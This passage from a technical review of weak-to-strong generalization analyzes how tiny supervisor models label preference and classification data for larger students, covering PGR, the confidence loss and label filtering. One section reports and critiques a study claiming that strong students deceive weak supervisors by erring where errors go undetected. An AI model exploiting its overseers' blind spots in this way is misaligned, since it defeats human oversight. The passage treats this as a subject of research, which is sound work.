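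| Yang and colleagues, preference optimization | GPT-2 and larger models | Mistral-7B | Hard | Pair agreement |
| Tao and Li | OPT-125M | OPT-13B | Hard | Quality of new responses |
| *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* | Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B | 8B models | Soft | Pair agreement, on the same dataset and on others |

### Students of GPT-2

Yang and colleagues used CAI-Harmless, a public dataset in which the preferred response is the less harmful one. They used 4,000 pairs to train the supervisors, 4,000 for weak labels and 4,000 for testing. In reward modeling with soft labels, students beat their supervisors in most cases. This sounds more encouraging than a PGR of 10% but is consistent with it, since OpenAI's students also beat their supervisors almost everywhere. The accuracies appear only in graphs and come from single training runs. With 4,000 test pairs, the standard error of each accuracy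 is up to 0.8 points, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Their accuracy formula counts a pair as correct if the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.5 or more, so a model that scored all responses exactly alike would have an accuracy of 100%. Exact ties should be rare with real models, but they could matter for degenerate supervisors, so anyone who reuses the formula with a very small supervisor should check for them.

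The same group then tried *preference optimization*, which trains a language model directly, without a separate reward model, to give the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. The results got worse. When the supervisor was one of the two smallest GPT-2 models, the students were less accurate than the supervisor. Even with better supervisors, the students didn't consistently outperform them.

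Several things changed between the two experiments. In the second, the student received only the supervisor's choice for each pair, without the probability. It also first trained to reproduce the responses the supervisor had chosen, so wrong choices affected it twice. The score changed too. SimPO, the main method in these tests, ranks responses by their average log-probability per token, which may favor a predictable response over a less harmful one. Dropping the probabilities, known as hardening, is a plausible cause because it removes any sign of the supervisor's uncertainty, which was probably greatest for the smallest supervisors. But the experiment can't separate the effect of hardening from those of the other changes.

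The reward-modeling results of Yang and colleagues and the mostly positive GPT-2 results on preference data in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* make it hard to claim that GPT-2 is simply too small to supervise on preferences.

### Does a tiny supervisor invite deception?

Yang and colleagues added a second training objective that conflicted with harmlessness and looked at the pairs that the student now got wrong but had got right without it. Their *deception score* is the share of these new errors on pairs where the ceiling model is confident of the right answer (the cut-off is a probability of 0.75) and the supervisor isn't. Scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when GPT-2-Base was the supervisor. They read this as a sign that strong students sacrifice accuracy where the supervisor can't detect the errors, which is their main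 claim.

High scores with a near-chance supervisor have a simpler explanation. If the supervisor's probabilities are all close to 0.5, it is below the cut-off on every pair, and the score becomes the share of new errors that fall on pairs where the ceiling model is confident. A weak enough supervisor therefore produces a high score without any change in the student's behavior. Yang and colleagues address a related problem by showing that the score grows faster with student size than the share of pairs on which it could arise. But they illustrate this with GPT-2-XL, the largest of the four supervisors, which does not explain the high scores with GPT-2-Base.

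They also compared students with ceiling models when there was no conflicting objective and found a similar pattern, but they acknowledge that ordinary errors in the weak labels could explain the pattern in that case.

### A 125-million-parameter supervisor that matched human labels

Tao and Li's results seem to contradict the 2023 findings. They used Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, with about 100,000 training pairs after filtering. They trained OPT-125M on part of the human preferences, then used it to choose the better response in each remaining pair. They trained students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on these choices and, for comparison, trained copies of these students on the human preferences for the same pairs.

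The students then wrote new responses, which a large reward model scored. Students trained on OPT-125M's labels scored about as well as those trained on human preferences, and sometimes better. Larger students did better than smaller ones. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B scored consistently higher when trained on OPT-125M's labels than on human ones. GPT-4 also compared the two kinds of student on 100 test prompts, and each won about half the time. With so few prompts, a 50% win rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so this test could miss a modest difference.

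In a separate test, the supervisor's size made little difference. A 1.3-billion-parameter student did about equally well with labels from OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B. Labels from GPT-4, which was prompted but not trained on the dataset, were sometimes worse than those from OPT-125M.

Tiny supervisors may be excellent judges, or this measure may not be very sensitive to the quality of the labels. If labels from a 125-million-parameter model, an 8-billion-parameter model and people all lead to similar responses, much of the improvement may come from something all the students share. For instance, all of them were also trained to reproduce the responses marked as better, and in many pairs both responses may be decent, so a student could learn from a decent response even when the label was wrong. Training students on randomly chosen preferences would show how much the labels contribute.

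As in text classification, hard labels with random errors can still move the student in a useful direction. If each label is right with probability 0.6, the loss is lowest when the student scores the better response higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Over thousands of pairs, this could make a model's responses more polite or more cautious. Pair agreement is a harsher test because every close call counts as right or wrong. A chatbot can improve noticeably by learning only what the clear cases have in common. Tao and Li found that their supervisor agreed well with people when one response was clearly better and was uncertain when the difference was subtle.

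Their method would also hide a supervisor that had learned nothing. It scores a response by how much more probable preference training made it:

r = β · log( probability after preference training / probability before )

where β is a constant. If preference training left the supervisor unchanged, the ratio would be 1 and every score would be zero. In a tie, the rule picks the second response of the pair. The students would then receive confident labels that depend only on the order in which the responses were stored. OPT-125M evidently did better than that, but the final labels alone would not show how close a supervisor had come to it.

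### When the small model is already good enough

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, the supervisors were often almost as good as the ceiling. With Qwen models on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, one student had a PGR of 1537.5%. Even if that student had gained 3 points, a PGR that high would imply a gap of only 0.2 points between supervisor and ceiling, which is far too small for a meaningful PGR.

The gains from plain finetuning could also shrink on other data. A Qwen student trained on weak labels for Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on new pairs from the same dataset, but by only 0.52 points on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. The student may have learned some habits of one group of annotators along with a more general idea of harmlessness.

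Other methods can show the opposite pattern. In SEAM, the strong model writes rationales based on stated principles, and the weak model uses them to choose a label. A Llama student trained this way on the helpfulness dataset HelpSteer3 scored 15.67 points below its supervisor on that dataset but 9.95 points above it on Anthropic's helpfulness data. So even when success is always measured by pair agreement, the result can depend on the test dataset.

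### Why do students recover so little?

Burns and colleagues leave open why their reward-modeling results differ from their text results. One obvious possible cause is noise in the true labels, since people who annotate preferences often disagree. Tao and Li's results give this some support. When their supervisor, OPT-125M, disagreed with the human annotators, its choice was of higher quality nearly half the time. The human labels on those pairs were therefore hardly more reliable than the supervisor's, which would also explain why training on either set gave similar results.

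Random noise in the test labels can explain a small gain in points, but not a low PGR. If annotators pick the worse response with probability e, independently of the models' errors, a model that picks the better response with probability a agrees with them with probability

e + (1 − 2e) · a

This shrinks every difference between two models by the same factor, 1 − 2e. Here is an invented example with e = 25%:

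| | Picks the better response | Agrees with the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 74% | 62% |
| Student | 76% | 63% |
| Ceiling | 94% | 72% |
| Gain | 2 points | 1 point |
| PGR | 10% | 10% |

The noise halves both the gain and the gap, so the PGR stays the same. It also makes a very good ceiling model look mediocre. Real annotators make more mistakes on close comparisons than on clear ones, so the factor won't be exactly the same for all models. These mistakes also affect the training data, but the supervisor and the ceiling model both learn from that data, and the effect on PGR could go either way. Noise is a good explanation for the low ceiling, but it probably doesn't explain why 90% of the gap isn't recovered.

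The student may know less about this task than about text classification tasks. A large pretrained model has probably read many correct answers to science questions, but it is less likely to know how ChatGPT's annotators would choose between a thorough response and a brief one. A ceiling model can learn such conventions from the true labels, whereas the student gets only what the supervisor has learned of them. Training on the response text raises PGR without adding any preference labels, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the text may have shown the student what stronger writers do.

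The supervisor's errors might also be unusually easy to copy. On reward modeling, as on the other tasks, Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied some errors. But a small gain doesn't imply that a student copied nearly all of its supervisor's labels. Out of 100 pairs, a student gains one point over its supervisor if it corrects 2 of the supervisor's errors and makes 1 new one, or if it corrects 10 and makes 9 new ones. It agrees with the supervisor on 97% of pairs in the first case and 81% in the second.

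Larger students agreed less with the weak labels, but PGR stayed low. Many of their disagreements must therefore have been mistakes, which suggests that they did not clearly represent the annotators' preferences. The early-stopping results support this. Stopping at the best moment, before the student had learned more of the supervisor's errors, added about 15 points of PGR on text tasks but only about 5 on reward modeling. Errors copied later in training therefore account for a small part of the missing recovery. A student could still learn the easiest errors in the first few batches, which early stopping would not prevent.

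## Why does a strong student copy some errors and ignore others?

Training rewards the student for matching the supervisor's average label for each kind of input. Errors that can't be predicted from the input can therefore cancel out, as long as the right label is still more common. But if the supervisor wrongly answers "no" whenever a question contains the word "never", the student can learn that rule and copy the errors.

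A trained supervisor gives the same input the same probability every time, so a student with unlimited data and enough capacity would learn to match it on every input, and PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues make this argument, but it doesn't explain why their students improved on their supervisors.

### Learning the task before the errors

Finetuning passes only a few times over a limited number of labels, so what a student learns depends heavily on what it already represents from pretraining.

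A toy model shows how. Imagine a student with two internal features, each of which takes the value +s or −s. One tracks the true answer, and the other tracks a cue that the supervisor relies on. If the student starts out undecided, the first training step changes its output along each feature in proportion to

s² · (a − ½)

where a is how often the feature agrees with the weak labels. Here are some invented values:

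| Feature | Strength s | Agreement a | Initial learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, supervisor 60% accurate | 1 | 0.60 | 0.100 |
| True answer, supervisor 52% accurate | 1 | 0.52 | 0.020 |
| Supervisor's cue | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.036 |

With the 60% supervisor, the student learns the true distinction almost three times as fast as the cue. The cue predicts the labels much better, but pretraining has made the true distinction prominent enough to compensate. With the 52% supervisor, the student learns the cue first. This is only a sketch, because real students have many overlapping features that also change during training. Still, it suggests that pretrained knowledge could protect a student from the errors of a mediocre supervisor but not from those of a near-chance one.

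It also suggests that later in training, once the student gets most answers right, much of its remaining loss comes from examples with wrong labels. The student can reduce that loss only by learning what the wrong labels have in common.

### Accuracy can fall within a single pass

Burns and colleagues saw this pattern in reward modeling, where the accuracy of students with much weaker supervisors often peaked early and then fell. When supervisor and student were close in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training.

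Overfitting usually means memorizing particular examples after seeing them repeatedly. These students saw each comparison only once, so they must have learned something general about the supervisor's errors.

Stopping training at the peak added about 5 points of PGR in reward modeling and 15 in text classification. The usual stopping rule for text classification, which checks agreement with held-out weak labels, gave only about 5 of those 15 points, because agreement with the supervisor's labels keeps rising after the student starts to copy the supervisor's errors.

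Burns and colleagues caution that these gains may be a little exaggerated, because the best of many noisy accuracy measurements is slightly too high. The gains are also medians over many pairs of models, so they don't show how large they would be with near-chance supervisors.

### Larger students copy fewer errors

Agreement is the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. If the supervisor's accuracy is a, and the student repeats a share c of its right answers and w of its wrong ones, then on yes-or-no questions

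agreement = a · c + (1 − a) · w

If a supervisor is 60% accurate and a student repeats 95% of the supervisor's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, the two agree on 81% of questions. The student repeats right answers on 57% of questions and corrects wrong ones on another 16%, so it scores 73%.

In the 2023 experiments, plain finetuning made students copy some errors on all three kinds of task, but larger students copied fewer. Larger students also agreed less with the supervisor overall, and the drop was especially clear on questions the supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, since larger students have more capacity to fit the labels. They cite earlier work which also found that models trained to match another model's predictions do so poorly, even when they have the capacity.

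A large model may ignore some of its supervisor's errors because it has strong features for many real distinctions but none for the quirks of a particular small model. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make their results too optimistic as an analogy for human supervision. A model trained on a great deal of human writing may be very good at predicting people's answers, including their mistakes.

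Near chance, the gain depends almost entirely on the difference between c and w. With a supervisor at exactly 50%, the student's gain is

½ · (c − w)

A student gains nothing if it repeats its supervisor's right and wrong answers at the same rate, whether that rate is 80% or 50%. Low agreement with a near-chance supervisor is therefore not evidence that the student has corrected anything. Burns and colleagues give separate figures for right and wrong answers, but these don't show whether students correct near-chance supervisors, because they average over datasets on which the smallest supervisors probably ranged from near chance to fairly accurate.

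A student can also learn more than its answers show. Burns and colleagues finetuned large models on weak labels and then used true labels to train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal representations without changing them. The probe averaged 78% on a subset of the text datasets, compared with 72% for a probe on the model before finetuning, so training on partly wrong labels made the true distinction easier to read from the representations. The probe also scored noticeably higher than the student's own answers, so some of the copying seems to happen in the last step, where the student turns its representations into an answer.

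### Same accuracy, different errors

If students copy only the errors they can predict, two equally accurate supervisors should produce very different students. Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial labels.

One experiment used linear probes as both supervisor and student. The supervisor received only the first k numbers of a mid-sized model's representation of each SciQ question, while the student received all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any of the supervisor's answers exactly by ignoring the additional numbers. The supervisor was trained on 10,000 true labels and the student on 13,000 hard weak labels. The student improved little on its supervisor, and the two agreed far more often than the supervisor was right.

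They then replaced the supervisor's errors with random flips of the true labels, keeping the accuracy the same. This time, students were substantially more accurate than their labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 numbers. Students averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so they recovered roughly the accuracy that this supervisor had without the noise.

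This may explain a failed attempt to improve ordinary weak-to-strong training. Burns and colleagues added random noise to real weak labels to make them harder to imitate. Students reproduced the supervisor's labels less well, especially early in training, but their final performance was no better. Where the supervisor is systematically wrong, adding random noise doesn't change which answer is most common.

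For a further experiment, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy as a real small supervisor:

| Label set | Where the errors are |
|---|---|
| Real supervisor | Wherever the small model was wrong |
| Random | On randomly chosen examples |
| Longest | On the longest texts |
| Shortest | On the shortest texts |
| Least confident | Where the ceiling model was least sure |
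| Confidently correct | Where the ceiling model was right and most sure |

Performance gap recovered (PGR) varied greatly between the sets. Students trained on a real supervisor's labels often improved at first and later copied its errors. They picked up the errors on the longest texts much faster. Students trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout training.

### Why a length rule does more harm than noise

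If a supervisor's labels are flipped on the longest texts, a student copying them has to determine the correct answer and then reverse it when the text is long. A supervisor that answers "yes" to every long text is even easier to copy, because the student needs only the text's length to predict those answers.

The training loss shows how strong the temptation is. Here are the lowest average losses a student could reach on hard labels from three invented supervisors, depending on what information it uses:

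| Supervisor | Accuracy | Using nothing | Using the true distinction | Using text length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 52% | 0.6931 | 0.6923 | 0.6931 |
| "Yes" if the text is long | 52% | 0.6931 | 0.6923 | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the supervisor's errors are scattered, learning the true distinction lowers the loss by only 0.0008, but no other general rule lowers it at all. When the supervisor uses the length rule, the true distinction lowers the loss by the same amount, but length lowers it more than 800 times as much. Training therefore strongly favors using length if the student can detect it. With the constant supervisor, the student doesn't need to use the text at all.

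Copying the length rule does the most harm to a student that was already good at the task. A student that could answer 70% of the questions before training would drop to 52%. If the errors were scattered instead, the student's knowledge would still be the best available guide to the labels. But scattered errors aren't harmless in practice, because accidental patterns in a few thousand labels can easily be worth more than 0.0008.

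The artificial label sets matched real supervisors in accuracy, but Burns and colleagues do not discuss sets near 52% separately. This explanation therefore uses calculation to extend their finding to near-chance supervisors.

### Writing the weak label into the prompt

The most direct test of imitation made the weak labels very easy for the student to predict. Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt, presenting the supervisor's answer as someone's opinion and asking what the student thought. The student still had all its pretrained knowledge, and the training labels were the same.

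With plain finetuning, the mean PGR across tasks was 0.002 ± 0.003, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. The gain disappeared even though the student knew as much as before, so the supervisor's accuracy and the student's knowledge can't determine it alone. The gain also depends on how easily the student can predict the labels in some other way.

The PGR of 0.2 on the original tasks is close to the median for GPT-4 with the smallest supervisor, which suggests that the supervisors in this test were also very weak. But the result is best read as an extreme case, because an opinion in the prompt predicts the supervisor's errors perfectly, and no real supervisor's errors are that easy to predict.

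### Mistakes surrounded by correct labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a condition under which errors are hard to copy. Mislabeled texts must have many correctly labeled neighbors, which might be their paraphrases, and the student must give neighbors the same answer. To copy the mistake on one text, the student would then have to contradict the correct labels on many others.

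Within one class, the paper bounds the student's error by

2α / (1 − 2α) · u + d + α · (1 − 1.5c)

where α is the supervisor's error rate, u is the share of examples on which the student does not treat all neighbors alike, and d is how often it disagrees with the weak labels. The number c measures how well correct and incorrect labels are mixed among neighbors. If c is large and the other terms are small, the student must be more accurate than its supervisor. If c is zero, the bound is no better than the supervisor's own error rate.

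A length rule would do badly on this condition. Paraphrases of a long text are mostly long too, so a mislabeled text has mostly mislabeled neighbors and c is close to zero. A constant supervisor, such as one that always answers "yes", violates the theorem's assumption that α is below one half in every class, because it is wrong on every example whose answer is "no".

Even when the assumptions hold, the bound is not very informative when the supervisor's accuracy is near chance. The factor in front of u is 0.67 when the supervisor's error rate is 20%, but 24 when it is 48%. At the higher error rate, if the student treats neighbors differently on 2% of examples, the bound rises by 48 percentage points.

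The paper's own test used movie reviews. The supervisor was a rule that counted the words "incredible" and "horrible", and the student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text model. On the reviews that the rule labeled, the results were:

| True class | Estimated c | Rule's error | Student's error (worst of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

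The student corrected the labels in only one of the two classes, the one where they were already fairly good and correct labels were well mixed with wrong ones. This pattern fits the theory, but two classes in one dataset are thin evidence, and the labels came from a keyword rule rather than a near-chance language model.

### Why more training can undo a gain

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a case where the student corrects the supervisor's labels early in training. The examples contain an easy signal, a hard signal or both, along with noise. The supervisor, a linear network, can learn only the easy signal. It labels nearly every example with that signal correctly and guesses on the rest. The student, a nonlinear network, can learn both signals. It learns the hard one from examples that contain both, because the easy signal lets the supervisor label nearly all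 of them correctly.

Oh and colleagues prove that, when labels are plentiful, the student reaches a point early in training where it gives the true answer on every training example, including the mislabeled ones. In their simulations, further training lowered its accuracy, often to about the supervisor's level. They suggest, but do not prove, that correctly labeled examples contribute less to the training signal as the student becomes confident on them, so that the wrong labels come to dominate and the student begins to forget the hard signal.

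The outcome depended on the number of weak labels. The simulated supervisor was 85% accurate. A student with 75 labels ended close to that level, and one with 2,000 finished above it. With 20,000 labels, the student became nearly perfect and then declined. The same group found a milder version with altered images of handwritten digits, where the gain was 2.4 points with 1,000 labels and 0.7 points with 2,500. That trend is only suggestive, because the students' scores varied by 1 to 4 points between runs and each had only five runs.

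The theorem does not cover near-chance supervisors. It requires examples with both signals to be much more common than examples with only the hard signal. The hard-only examples must then make up less than half of the data, and since these are the only examples on which the supervisor guesses, its accuracy must be above 75%. A near-chance supervisor would give the student few reliably labeled examples to learn from.

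Burns and colleagues trained language models on correctly labeled text examples of limited difficulty, keeping the number of examples constant. Accuracy generally rose when they allowed harder examples, although large models often did well with easy ones alone. Some of the gap to the ceiling might therefore remain even if the student copied no errors.

### Two outcomes when the labels are close to random

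*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* deals with near-chance supervisors. Both models are linear classifiers on random features that stand in for those learned in pretraining. The supervisor trains on n true labels, and its accuracy approaches 50% as n grows. The student trains on more labels, m = n^u with u above 1, but these are weak labels. It has all the supervisor's features, so it could copy the supervisor perfectly, but its features emphasize the true distinction more.

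A classifier's accuracy in this model is

½ + (1/π) · arctan(λ)

where λ is the strength of the true signal in its output relative to everything else. An accuracy of 52% corresponds to a λ of about 0.06, and 90% to about 3.1. The supervisor's labels contain a trace of the true signal and a lot of irrelevant variation. If the student's features emphasize the true signal enough, training on many labels strengthens the trace and spreads the rest thinly over many features.

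Under the theorem's conditions, the student's accuracy approaches 100% if

u > q′ + r′ − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

and 50% if u is below that value. The student has n^p features, and pretraining emphasizes n^r directions among them, less strongly as q increases. The primed letters are the supervisor's values. For example, p = 2, q = 1.1 and r = 0.2 for the student, with q′ = 1.4 and r′ = 0.2 for a supervisor that also has n² features, put the boundary at 1.2. With 10,000 true labels, that would be about 63,000 weak ones, though the theorem describes growth rates and not exact numbers.

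Labels that are almost random can train an almost perfect student or be useless, depending on how many there are and what the student already represents. In the two-class case, using the supervisor's scores instead of hard labels would not move the boundary.

This seems to conflict with the SciQ experiment, where a student that could reproduce its supervisor's errors gained little. The number of labels may explain the difference. According to the paper, a student should imitate its supervisor when weak labels far outnumber the student's features. The SciQ student had 13,000 labels and probably no more than a few thousand features. A fully finetuned language model has far more parameters than labels, so it is closer to the theorem's setting.

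The theorem still can't predict what happens with a GPT-2-level supervisor. It assumes that weak labels greatly outnumber true ones, while the 2023 text experiments split each dataset in half. The paper also notes that real data rarely meets the conditions for such a sharp boundary. It tests its predictions only on simulated data, with n = 50, so the strongest theoretical result on near-chance supervisors remains untested on language models.

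### Is a different supervisor a better one?

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which attributes gains to complementary knowledge, measures the similarity of two models as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement takes the models' probabilities into account, and the chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors, and the relationship was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

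The similarity measure is misleading when the supervisor's labels are degenerate. A supervisor that gives every answer a probability of 0.5 has zero similarity to any student, because the observed agreement and the chance agreement are both 0.5. A supervisor that always answers "yes" also has zero similarity if the student answers "yes" half the time. Both score the same as an unrelated model would, but they have no knowledge to contribute. Low similarity therefore suggests a good gain only when the supervisor is clearly better than chance.

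Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, avoid this problem by splitting the supervisor's error into two parts. The student inherits the part that it can represent, I, and filters out the part that it can't, N. If F is the error that the student would have even with true labels, then

supervisor's error = I + N

student's error = I + F

gain = N − F

These are squared errors, so a positive gain means the student's error is lower. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

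The formula also correctly gives zero gain for a constant supervisor, however capable the student is. Such a supervisor misses all the variation in the true answer, so the part of its error that the student can't represent is the same as the part of the true answer that the student can't represent, and N equals F. The errors of a length rule fall mostly under I if the student represents both length and the true distinction. Scattered errors fall mostly under N.

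These equations assume that the student learns linearly from fixed representations. Finetuning a whole language model breaks that assumption, so the equations are at best a guide to the experiments with GPT-2-level supervisors.

Li and Cai also show that nobody can work out N and I from the supervisors' answers alone. In one of their examples, two possible worlds have the same inputs and supervisors' answers but different true answers. Training on the first supervisor raises the error by 1 in one world and lowers it by 3 in the other. Telling the two worlds apart requires true labels. The number of labels needed depends mainly on how the supervisors' effects on the student differ, not on the size of the student's representation.

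## Which changes to training help when the supervisor is tiny?

Labels from a near-chance supervisor contain very little information, which limits what any training method can get out of them. Suppose each hard label on a balanced yes-or-no task is right with probability a, and the errors are unrelated to the input. Each label then carries

1 + a · log₂ a + (1 − a) · log₂(1 − a)

bits of information about the true answer. At 60% accuracy this is 0.029 bits, so 10,000 labels carry at most 290 bits. At 52% they carry at most 12. Twelve bits could pick out one distinction from a few thousand that the student already represents, but they are far too few to teach it a new one. A method that gets a good student out of such labels must therefore take most of its information from somewhere else, such as the student's pretraining, known facts about the task, or true labels.

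### The confidence loss

The most successful change on text classification in the 2023 study was the confidence loss. Burns and colleagues kept the usual cross-entropy but trained the student on a mixture of the weak label and its own current answer:

target = (1 − α) · w + α · h

Here w is the weak label, α is a weight between 0 and 1, and h is the student's prediction after hardening to 1 or 0. The cut-off for hardening is the median of the student's predictions in each batch, not 0.5.

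An invented batch of four texts (the real batches had 32) shows the effect when α is 0.5:

| Text | Weak label w | Student's prediction | Hardened prediction h | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.765 |
| C | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.265 |
| D | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.255 |

Every weak label is above 0.5, so plain finetuning would train the student to answer "yes" to all four texts. The confidence loss sets the targets for C and D far below 0.5 because the student was less sure of "yes" on those two than on A and B.

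The weight α on the student's own answers starts at 0 and rises linearly over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learns almost entirely from the weak labels at first, and its own answers count for more later, when it has presumably learned what the task is.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were 90%, this would raise the student's score from about 67.5% to nearly 84%. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss. The loss also failed to help, or did harm, in some cases where the supervisor and student were close in size or where larger models do worse even with true labels.

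With the confidence loss, students improved mainly by copying fewer of the supervisor's errors. In a handful of settings, their accuracy was higher than their agreement with the weak labels. When the gap between the models was large, early stopping on true labels added only about 5 points of PGR with the loss, versus about 15 without it, which suggests that there was less copying to prevent late in training. Students that could read the supervisor's answer in the prompt still did poorly with the loss, with a mean PGR of 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

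The weak labels are the same as in plain finetuning, and the added term contains only the student's own answers. The extra accuracy must therefore come largely from what the student learned in pretraining, with the labels indicating which task to do.

### What the half-and-half cut-off adds

The cut-off also builds in the fact that half of the answers are "yes". Under plain finetuning, a student that always answers "yes" perfectly matches a supervisor that does the same. Under the confidence loss, half of the student's targets in every batch move toward "no", so a constant answer no longer gives the lowest loss.

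This does little harm on balanced data. A random batch of 32 usually has between 13 and 19 "yes" answers, so even a student that ranked every text correctly would get about two wrong hardened answers per batch. If 62% of the answers were "yes", as in BoolQ's original data, the same student would get about four, nearly all of them "no" where the correct answer is "yes".

For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the class shares from the supervisor's predictions. With a constant supervisor, the result would depend on the estimation method. If the supervisor gives every text a 0.54 probability of "yes", averaging its probabilities gives an estimate of 54% "yes" answers, which may be about right. Counting its top choices instead gives 100%, which would bring back the constant answer.

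The balancing made little difference for most models and datasets but a significant one in a few settings, which Burns and colleagues do not identify. Settings with degenerate labels are obvious candidates. They also tried simpler losses that push the student's probability away from 0.5 in either direction. These generally did less well, and the results were negative when the training data was highly imbalanced or when they left out the rebalancing. That makes sense if the student leans slightly toward "yes" on every text, because pushing its probability away from 0.5 would make it answer "yes" confidently every time.

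### Could the loss lock in the wrong distinction?

Knowing the class balance rules out giving every text the same answer, but the student can still answer wrongly. A student that answers "yes" to the longer half of the texts satisfies the cut-off just as well as one that answers correctly. Burns and colleagues do not describe this kind of failure; it is inferred here from the formula.

The hardened answers reinforce whatever ranking the student has when α begins to rise, and a near-chance supervisor's labels have very little time to change that ranking. Suppose the supervisor's soft labels all lie between 0.48 and 0.52. Once α passes 0.04, the student's own answer determines which side of 0.5 the target falls on. If α rises linearly to 0.5 over the first 20% of training, it passes 0.04 after about 1.5% of training. With 10,000 labels, two epochs and batches of 32, that is ten batches, or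 about 320 labels. At 52% accuracy, about 166 of those labels would be right and 154 wrong.

This change would help a student whose pretrained features already track the true answer. Students apparently had such features on many of the 2023 datasets, since they came close to the ceiling even with the smallest supervisors. If a student began with a misleading ranking, little would correct it.

Experiments with the real GPT-2 show how differently the loss can work with two supervisors of the same accuracy. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used GPT-2 to supervise Qwen-14B:

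| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 supervisor | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Student, plain finetuning | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| Student, confidence loss | 82.2% | 62.2% | 73.4% |
| Student, selective training | 83.3% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| Ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

On SciQ, where guessing scores about 50%, the supervisor was well above chance, and the confidence loss scored 4.3 points higher than plain finetuning. On BoolQ, the supervisor was less than three points above always answering "yes", assuming the study kept the class proportions in OpenAI's code. Plain finetuning recovered one point of the 25-point gap on BoolQ, while the confidence loss left the student 2.7 points below its supervisor, a PGR of −11%.

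The dataset alone can't explain the damage, because the confidence loss beat plain finetuning by 1.7 points on BoolQ when Qwen-1.8B supplied the labels with 78.9% accuracy. So on this dataset it helped with a good supervisor and hurt with one that had learned little beyond the majority class. This supports the lock-in explanation but doesn't confirm it. The student's 62.2% is almost exactly what always answering "yes" would score, so the student may have stopped distinguishing "yes" from "no" altogether, and the paper doesn't specify how the cut-off was set.

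### Little effect between smaller models

EleutherAI tested the confidence loss with its half-billion-parameter supervisor and eight-billion-parameter student. It set the threshold for hardening the student's predictions at the median of the most recent 32 and used an α of 0.5. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .135). This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 2023 result, because OpenAI's own curves also show hardly any effect for a pair of similar sizes, according to EleutherAI's estimate of OpenAI's model sizes.

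EleutherAI's other changes had no consistent benefit:

- replacing the hardened predictions with the student's actual probabilities, which amounts to a penalty on uncertainty
- training only on examples where the student was unsure
- having the trained student relabel its own training data for a fresh copy of itself, twice over
- dropping the 10% of labels that disagreed most with a simple classifier trained on the student's internal representations

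The last of these did worse than ordinary training. The classifier had learned from the weak labels, so it could easily have picked up their errors.

Burns and colleagues also tried general ways of stopping a model from fitting bad labels. Stronger weight decay, dropout, LoRA, rephrased inputs, averaging the weights over training and a loss designed for noisy labels all failed to improve on plain finetuning, although they warn that they didn't tune each method fully. None of these methods gives the student information about which distinction the labels are supposed to mark. By contrast, two changes that helped on other tasks add something new to training. Bootstrapping adds intermediate models, and finetuning on response text adds unlabeled responses.

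Burns and colleagues had some success with a loss that multiplies the weak supervisor's and the student's probabilities and rescales the result to get the training target. It beat plain finetuning on two text datasets but did worse than the main confidence loss. If the weak label is 0.52 and the student's prediction is 0.58, the target is 0.60, so the target stays close to the student's prediction when the label is near chance. Because this loss doesn't require comparing examples across a batch, they suggest it might suit tasks where the model writes its answer.

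### Keeping only the most confident labels

Confidence filtering selects training examples by the supervisor's confidence, which is already in the soft labels. Burns and colleagues kept only the most confident 5% to 20% of examples in each class. On both text and chess, this helped when the labels were only around 60% accurate, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%.

They also found that the weak labels were usually well calibrated, so labels with a probability of 0.8 were right about 80% of the time. A supervisor with 60% accuracy overall could then be right on 85% of its most confident tenth and close to guessing on much of the rest. Discarding most of the data is worthwhile if the discarded labels are that poor. A supervisor with 80% accuracy makes far fewer errors, so discarding its less confident labels removes fewer mistakes and also loses many good labels.

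Filtering needs a subset of examples that the supervisor labels reliably, and an average accuracy of 52% doesn't show whether one exists. If a calibrated supervisor's probabilities all lie between 0.51 and 0.53, its best labels are right only 53% of the time. Filtering therefore won't necessarily work even better at 52%. Choosing within each class prevents the filter from keeping only "yes" labels, but this again uses knowledge of the class balance.

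### Two methods that also use true labels

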